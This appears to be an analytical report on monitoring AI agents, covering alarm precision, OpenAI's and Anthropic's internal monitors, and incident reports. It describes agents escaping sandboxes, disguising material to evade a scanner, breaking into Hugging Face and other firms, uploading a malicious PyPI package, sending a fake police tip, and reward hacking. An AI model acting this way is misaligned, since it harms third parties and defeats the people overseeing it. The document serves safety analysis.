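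Checking an agent's claims can also provide strong evidence of a violation. Fayyazi and colleagues examined published customer-service runs by four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The agents made 227 changes that broke policy. In 26% of these cases, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, for instance that a booking was less than 24 hours old. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.45%, which would make the likelihood ratio at least 58, compared with about 9 for the activation monitor. A monitor would have to look up the booking to use this signal, and it would miss most violations.

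### When written reasoning stops helping

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that read only actions with monitors that also read the chain of thought, on agents that might pursue an unauthorized side task. Reading the chain of thought helped most when the agent mentioned the side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper still relies mainly on actions, because the chain of thought may be unavailable or may not reflect what drove the agent.

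Written reasoning can also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card at length, reports that Astra can also do more without written reasoning. If a model can choose and carry out an unauthorized step without reasoning about it in writing, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can't detect that step.

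Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. The commentary quotes a test of whether models could follow instructions about that reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A monitor can therefore rely less on what Astra writes, though the test doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary work.

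OpenAI suggests that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. When its testers gave Astra hidden maths problems that it had to work through in writing, a monitor that read everything always noticed. But the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which made its job easier. The commentary objects that useful notes need not be incriminating, since a plotter can write down train times without mentioning the plot. This seems right, because an agent could work out the order of some commands in its reasoning without ever mentioning that it lacks permission to run them.

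Many kinds of damage can be identified from an agent's actions alone. A deletion, for example, appears in the log whether or not the agent mentioned it in its written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. Such monitors have much more trouble detecting an agent that deliberately does a task badly, because poor work can look like an honest mistake.

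Monitoring both an agent's reasoning and its actions also has limits. OpenAI's system card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. "Full context" means the monitor saw the reasoning, the actions and their results. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted in the commentary, says such monitors still work reliably in practice.

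Newer designs do more computation before writing each word, which may be one reason for the decline. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. They planted hints in questions and checked whether the models acknowledged using them in their reasoning. When they told one model to conceal the hint, its score on logic questions fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. But extra passes made little difference to the chain-of-thought scores on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. OpenAI denies that changes to Astra's design caused its decline.

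The scores in this research often can't be converted to precision. Suppose a hint raises a model's share of correct answers from 20% to 80%. Then at least (80 − 20) ÷ 80, or 75%, of the correct answers with the hint are due to it. If the monitor flags 60% of those correct answers, Wang and colleagues' score is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. The score is capped at 100%, and a monitor that flagged every answer would get 100% because the formula doesn't include the false-alarm rate.

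OpenAI's tests measure *recall*, another name for the detection rate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls this rate the "bottom-line" indicator because a model can evade monitors even when its reasoning scores well on every measure of quality. A company also needs to know the monitor's false-alarm rate.

### From a test score to a queue of alarms

Fayyazi and colleagues report both detection and false-alarm rates, which can be used to calculate precision. A detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% are round figures within their reported ranges. At those rates, in a balanced test with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted critical actions, the monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 100 false ones, for a precision of 90%.

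Suppose one critical action in 1,000 at a company is forbidden. Out of a million such actions, 1,000 are forbidden and the monitor flags 900 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 999,000, which adds 99,900 false alarms. Precision falls to 900 ÷ 100,800, or 0.9%. For half of its alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

The test can't establish whether such a low rate is achievable, because its approximately 18,000 permitted critical actions come from only 24 templates. If the monitor handles one kind of data export well, hundreds of variations on that export add little evidence about how it handles the rest of a company's work.

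A system can respond to a monitor's first flag automatically, so a false alarm need not go straight to a person. In Fayyazi and colleagues' system, the first flag in a run makes the agent redo the step while the system shifts the agent's internal activations away from violations. Later flags go to an approver before the action takes place. The researchers restarted runs from points just before an earlier violation, so violations were common without the monitor. With the monitor, the share of restarted runs with violations fell from 70% to 9% for Google's Gemma-4, but only from 78% to 60% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The agents still completed nearly all of the permitted work.

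The approver still received between 0.015 and 0.51 questions per permitted run, depending on the model. The hypothetical fleet of 10 million runs a month would therefore produce between 150,000 and 5.1 million questions. In one test, a language model answered most questions and passed a quarter of them to people. At that rate, people would receive at least 37,500 a month. A real fleet should produce fewer questions, because every test task contained a critical action and most ordinary runs would not contain one.

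A company can measure its own false-alarm rate before anyone has to act on the alarms. Canale and Soulis propose running their detector silently for a few weeks on a pilot group of employees. A company can also run a monitor for approved agents silently on ordinary traffic while people check a random sample of its alarms. If rogue runs are rare, most alarms will be false, and the number of alarms divided by the number of runs will be close to the false-alarm rate. Measuring the detection rate still requires staging rogue runs.

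## Monitors in daily use at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor the AI agents their own employees use and have published figures on the results. The figures come from ordinary work rather than staged tests, so they show roughly how many alarms a language-model monitor raises in practice. They are much less useful for estimating how many rogue agents the monitor misses.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

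OpenAI described its system in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor ran on the company's model GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each coding session after it ended. It saw the full conversation, including the developer's standing instructions and the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. It looked for behaviour that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and severity level and alerted staff to anything they should investigate. Staff saw only the suspicious sessions, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

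These agents could reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind OpenAI's safeguards, and in some cases try to alter the safeguards. OpenAI put the monitor's coverage of coding agents above 99.9%, with the rest mostly in custom or local setups. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR later estimated the monitoring system could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

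In five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal.

"Tens of millions" means at least 10 million, so the rate of moderate alerts was at most 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 50 million trajectories, the rate would be 1 in 50,000. Staff received about seven alerts a day, the same as the median for the phishing detector at the national laboratory.

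Since nearly all the trajectories were presumably harmless, the false-alarm rate at this level can't have been much above 1 in 10,000 either. That is a tenth of the rate assumed for the hypothetical fleet, which is a good result on real work. But the count leaves out anything the monitor rated below moderate. Tarre also doesn't report how many of the alerts were correct, so the monitor's precision is unknown.

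### What the alert count leaves unknown

A monitor can raise few alarms because agents rarely misbehave or because it misses most of what they do wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts OpenAI received were for real violations that nobody had staged, there would have been about 560 such violations at a detection rate of 90% and 5,000 at a detection rate of 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

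OpenAI can partly check its monitor against the suspicious agent behaviour that employees report through internal channels. The monitor flagged every interaction they reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports. If they were a random sample of all violations, ten reports, all flagged, would let OpenAI be 95% confident that the detection rate was above 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. With 100 reports, all flagged, the limit would be 97%.

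The violations that employees report are unlikely to be a random sample, because employees can report only what they notice. Suppose agents commit 100 conspicuous violations, such as deleting a colleague's files, and 100 quiet ones, such as reading files they don't need. The monitor flags all the conspicuous ones and 20 of the quiet ones. Employees report 30 conspicuous violations and no quiet ones. The monitor has flagged every violation that employees reported, but only 60% of all violations.

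When a monitor agrees with employees, that is therefore good evidence that it catches trouble a user would notice, but only weak evidence that it would catch an agent that hides its actions, because such an agent would probably hide them from the user too.

The staged tests could provide better evidence. If staff ran 500 tests and 400 set off alerts, the detection rate for those tests would be 80%. Calculating this rate requires counting the tests that set off no alert as well as those that did. OpenAI has run a separate evaluation in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and its latest monitor scored perfectly. The company notes that this task is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects.

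The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agents, since both come from the same developer. OpenAI has older models read the trajectories too, but this second check may not be independent. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may also get worse as the agents change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Even a reliable detection rate from March 2026 might not hold for agents running on a newer model.

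### Frequent overreach and no observed scheming

OpenAI's findings also show how much the base rate depends on what counts as rogue. Its models were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several workarounds, some of them disguised, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation or scheming.

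In a hypothetical breakdown, 600 of the 1,000 alerts come from tests and 400 from ordinary work, and 200 of those 400 are real cases of overreach. If the monitor read 20 million trajectories, it found overreach in one out of every 100,000. A team that wants to stop overreach would count half of the alerts from ordinary work as correct, while a team interested only in scheming would count none of them.

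The second team wouldn't know the base rate either. Zero alerts in 20 million trajectories puts a low upper limit on the rate of scheming only if the monitor catches a fair share of it, and nobody has a real case to test the monitor on.

Overreach is common enough for OpenAI to learn from. After the access case, OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions that had encouraged the behaviour, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. It can't improve its handling of scheming in the same way while it has no real examples.

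It may also be hard to tell an agent that disguises a command to finish a job faster from one that disguises it for a secret purpose, because both do much the same thing. The monitor has to infer the motive, largely from the agent's written reasoning. A report of "no scheming" therefore depends on the monitor's interpretation as well as the agents' behaviour.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

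The March figures came from agents that usually gave up when they met an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model that often kept trying. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

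In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, but it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

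In another case, the model tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions to a problem. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the material the scanner was looking for. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Persistence alone can get an agent past a restriction that rarely fails on any single attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An agent that gives up after five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.87. A test that ends after a few attempts would underestimate the second agent's success rate.

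OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable could lead to something nobody would approve. It built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

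The March monitor also read whole conversations, but only after they ended. If a run lasts a week, a review 30 minutes after it ends could come a week after the first violation. A live monitor can act much sooner, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm because it evaluates the same trajectory many times as it grows.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

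OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The recreated situations are close to the library of staged rogue runs that an organization needs when its agents change.

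The replay is useful evidence, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or a detection rate. It also tested the safeguards on the same incidents it had used to develop them, so they may do worse on new kinds of failure. The model didn't always misbehave the same way in the replay, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate every situation exactly.

Some of the "low severity" ratings are debatable. In one case, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The harm was low in both cases partly because the attempts failed. If the purpose is to estimate what the monitor would miss next time, grading what the agent attempted would make more sense.

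OpenAI then restored limited access. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, and has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Achieving both is possible if the monitor gets better at telling harmless runs from harmful ones. But if the company only raises the alarm threshold, it will probably lose some detections, as Raghav did.

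A small replay set can't show which of these happened. If the tuned monitor catches 20 out of 20 replayed failures, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would know only about circumvention that was detected.

If the user decides whether to continue after an alarm, false alarms are often recognized faster than a security team could manage, because users know what they asked for. Letting users decide also spreads the work of checking alarms over many people. But the user wants the task finished, and someone who has dismissed ten false alarms may not look closely at the eleventh.

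### Anthropic's sampled monitoring

Anthropic's monitors read some of its agent traffic in full and sample the rest. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on it, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors read. All the monitors work *offline*, meaning they read records after the event and can't block an action.

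| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
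| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from common agent software reaches a monitor that reads both prompt and output. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories a week to researchers who specialize in AI control. That is about seven a day, the same rate as at OpenAI. The match may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how much a small team can read.

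A monitor that reads only the output may be unable to tell a permitted deletion from a forbidden one, because the message or policy that authorizes an action is often in the prompt. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, the two differed by a single fact in what the agent had read.

Sampling has an even larger effect. When a system samples 0.2% of calls, a perfect monitor catches one violation in 500. About 350 separate violations would have to occur for an even chance of reading at least one. All the cyber-evaluation incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

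An agent that misbehaves throughout a run is easier to catch, provided the system samples each call separately. If a run contains ten suspicious calls, sampling 25% of calls gives a 94% chance of reading at least one, while sampling 0.2% gives a 2% chance.

Sampling doesn't affect precision, because it removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. A company's monitor could therefore have excellent precision and raise a manageable number of alarms while reading almost none of the traffic. The company would have to multiply the monitor's detection rate by the share of traffic the monitor reads to estimate its overall detection rate for single violations.

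The commentary also reports that the monitoring didn't cover all agent use and that it could be disabled in simple ways, which Anthropic described only in an unpublished version. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic learned of one group of unmonitored agents only because those agents deleted many jobs.

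Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes what the company changed after the cyber-evaluation incidents. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

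Ending a task on the first flag is more reasonable in an evaluation, which staff can run again, than in ordinary work, where a false alarm could destroy hours of progress. Attempts to break out should also be more common in evaluations, because the tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles. For both reasons, developers can set a lower threshold for evaluations than for office agents.

### Training environments and wrongly dismissed flags

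Anthropic also monitors the environments where it trains its models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A badly designed environment may give a high score for cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat after deployment.

By spring 2026, Anthropic had automated reviews of every environment before and during training. But it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and the people who had to decide whether each flag was right could not take on any more. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It reinstated them only after someone had fixed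 them.

With a base rate like this, even a mediocre detector is useful. Suppose 10% of environments are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 environments, it flags 90 faulty ones and 45 sound ones, so its precision is 67%. At the hypothetical fleet's base rate of one in a million, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.002%.

A reviewer in this situation should expect most flags to be correct. Yet Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were or why the reviewers were mistaken.

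Such mistakes lower the detection rate of the whole system. If reviewers dismiss a fifth of the correct flags in the example, 72 of the 100 faulty environments get fixed instead of 90. The monitor also looks less precise than it is, because the company would count only 72 of the 135 flags (53%) as correct. If it then made the monitor less sensitive to reduce the apparent false alarms, it would miss more faulty environments. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Having a second person check a random sample of dismissed flags would also show how often dismissals are wrong.

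Reviewing training environments could affect how often agents go rogue later. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as serious.

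This is fairly strong evidence that faulty environments can cause rogue behaviour, because the comparison included the same model without the extra training. It doesn't show how much these environments contribute in normal training, where they are mixed with many sound ones. But if the effect is substantial, removing the faulty environments would lower the base rate of rogue agents, leaving fewer for monitors to find.

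Training can also weaken monitors. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally scored models' chain of thought in some training runs, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It has since added technical safeguards against this. Monitoring during training carries a similar risk, because a model that loses points whenever a monitor catches it can improve its score by behaving well or by avoiding detection. Anthropic says it modified the escape classifier for its training environments to avoid encouraging evasion.

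### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

In an earlier risk assessment, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for previous models, and said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. The August report raised the rating to "low". According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic raised it mainly because of the cyber-evaluation incidents and acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

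Those arguments don't depend on monitoring alone. The *Risk Report* claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It rates the company "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, and "likely" to prevent one from less pervasive misalignment in internal use.

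In October, METR published its assessment of these claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

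Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. These changes didn't alter any conclusions.

Anthropic and METR therefore give similar ratings for different reasons. The difference matters because a safeguard that works may still work on a more capable model, while protection that comes from a model's limitations disappears as the model improves. If METR is right, a low number of serious incidents so far is weak evidence that Anthropic's monitors would catch a more capable agent that tried to avoid them.

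## Incident reports: what revealed agents that broke bounds

Between January and July 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organizations during evaluations. The companies' reports usually give the dates of the break-in and its discovery, and the signal that led to the discovery. These reports are the best evidence of how organizations catch rogue agents outside staged tests, although they cover only the agents that somebody caught.

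### Anthropic's search of old evaluation runs

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs in which it could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. The six runs made up three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

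All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company, took credentials, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but this never caused it to stop.

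Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

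Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its search and identified all three incidents by the second day. The earliest had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI's security systems reacted much faster and automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. This stopped the package from spreading but didn't lead anyone to the agent that had uploaded it.

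Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unexpected outbound traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He saw nothing in Anthropic's earlier answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports his view, since the search began only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

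### The transcripts that the search left out

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. To work quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. In one of these runs, an agent had broken into a third party's system in January, about seven months before anyone noticed.

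The agent was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It tried to abort the task, but an error in the test setup made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a way onto the internet and entered a machine it took to be part of the exercise. There it found a password, gained administrator access, and read one person's private information.

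The first search failed here because it never examined this run. The failed attempts to abort would have been an easy signal to check. A task that keeps running after eight attempts to stop it is worth reviewing whatever the agent intends.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken people about 1.5 million hours, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

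Finding all four incidents is encouraging but not strong evidence of a high detection rate. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the true rate could be as low as 47%, because a search with that rate would still find all four about 5% of the time. They were also the incidents that Anthropic already knew about when it planned the search.

### Reasoning that misled a monitor

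Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three original incidents. It reports that its new real-time monitors catch this kind of behaviour reliably. But its new offline monitors, which read the agent's chain of thought, would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. This led the monitor to classify the attack as doing no real harm.

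Early in that run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic later showed individual tool outputs from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as evidence of a real system. A monitor might therefore judge such a run better if it reads the tool outputs before the agent's explanation of them, although the experiment didn't test a monitor.

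Anthropic's first assessment had a similar weakness. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

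### Who detected the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion that prompted Anthropic's search also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server running Artifactory. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, stole credentials and copied private data.

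Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says that the company detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts alerts from its security systems. Several of those alerts, taken together, revealed the compromise. At that point Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to excerpts quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign. Most achieved nothing, and the successful ones were hard to pick out among thousands of failures.

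noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the same document, adds that several security systems had raised alerts during the attack. But the alerts had too low a severity rating, and nobody connected them in time. That fits with the company's first account if the connection came only towards the end. The busiest day was a Saturday, with 44% of the recorded actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

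OpenAI's first public statement can give a different impression of who discovered the activity. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had received several earlier signals.

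| Date | Signal at OpenAI | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search for reachable network services | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but let the evaluation continue |
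| July 5 | An alert followed a crash of the Artifactory server | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the July 19 alert, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and the two companies worked out together where it came from.

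The June 27 alert is the most instructive of the four. The tool detected real activity, and staff traced it to the right evaluation two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But staff were testing the agents' hacking ability, so they may have taken the port sweep for part of the test. The alert resembles the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues found in security centres, except that the activity wasn't benign.

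OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

Coverage was a problem here too, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding agents, not on research workloads such as this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert.

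### A form submission that was harmful in context

On July 18, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was running a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites. It reached the department's public tip site and filled in the form, posing as someone who might know about the case.

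The department flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

An agent with permission to use websites can fill in thousands of forms without doing harm. Signing up for a newsletter and sending false evidence to the police involve the same technical steps, so submitting a form has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Internet access was also part of the test, so it was useless as a warning sign. A monitor would have had to recognize that the information was invented and that someone might act on it.

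The police tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. In others, its models exploited basic coding flaws or got around requirements to pay fees. The affected organizations included the White House. Anthropic described these incidents as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, which is consistent with its September statement that it had found nothing else as severe. The October disclosures show how much the number of incidents depends on what an organization decides to count.

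### Firewall alarms during training

At Alibaba, network alarms exposed a research agent while it was still in training. According to the 2025 paper that introduced the agent, ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, so it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required.

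### Comparing the signals

| Incident | What exposed it | Who noticed | Time from act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Search of old transcripts for internet access | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Search of transcripts that the first search had missed | Anthropic | About seven months |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Several security alerts considered together | Hugging Face | About two and a half days |
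| Source of the same intrusion | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nine days |
| False police tip | Later discovery by the developer | Anthropic | 72 days |
| ROME's mining and hidden connection | Firewall alarms | Alibaba's research team | During training |

Network and security alerts exposed agents much sooner than transcript searches did. This doesn't prove that network data is better evidence, because the alerts came from systems running during the incidents, while Anthropic searched its transcripts months later. The four break-ins it found took 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, so a monitor that read those transcripts as they were written might have caught the agents within hours.

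Network alerts also left the cause unclear. Alibaba's team suspected an outside attacker, and Hugging Face knew that it was dealing with AI agents but not whose they were. A transcript can show what task an agent had and which command produced the suspicious traffic. Alibaba found the cause by combining network records with transcripts. An organization can do this quickly only if its network logs show which agent run made each connection.

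Outside organizations were an unreliable source of warnings. Hugging Face caught the intruders, but it has a security team and AI tools for sorting alerts. The two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. PyPI and the Philadelphia police both stopped something harmful without learning that an AI agent was responsible.

### Searching for something specific

Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days because it was looking for something specific. The runs should have had no internet access, so any sign of a real outside system deserved attention. Sommer and Paxson's advice to look for a narrow, well-understood threat worked well here.

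But someone first had to think of what to look for. Anthropic had held some of the transcripts since April and searched them only after OpenAI described a similar incident. Hugging Face's system, by contrast, detected an attack unlike any the company had handled before. Anomaly detection therefore has some value against new kinds of behaviour, though in this case it took more than two days.

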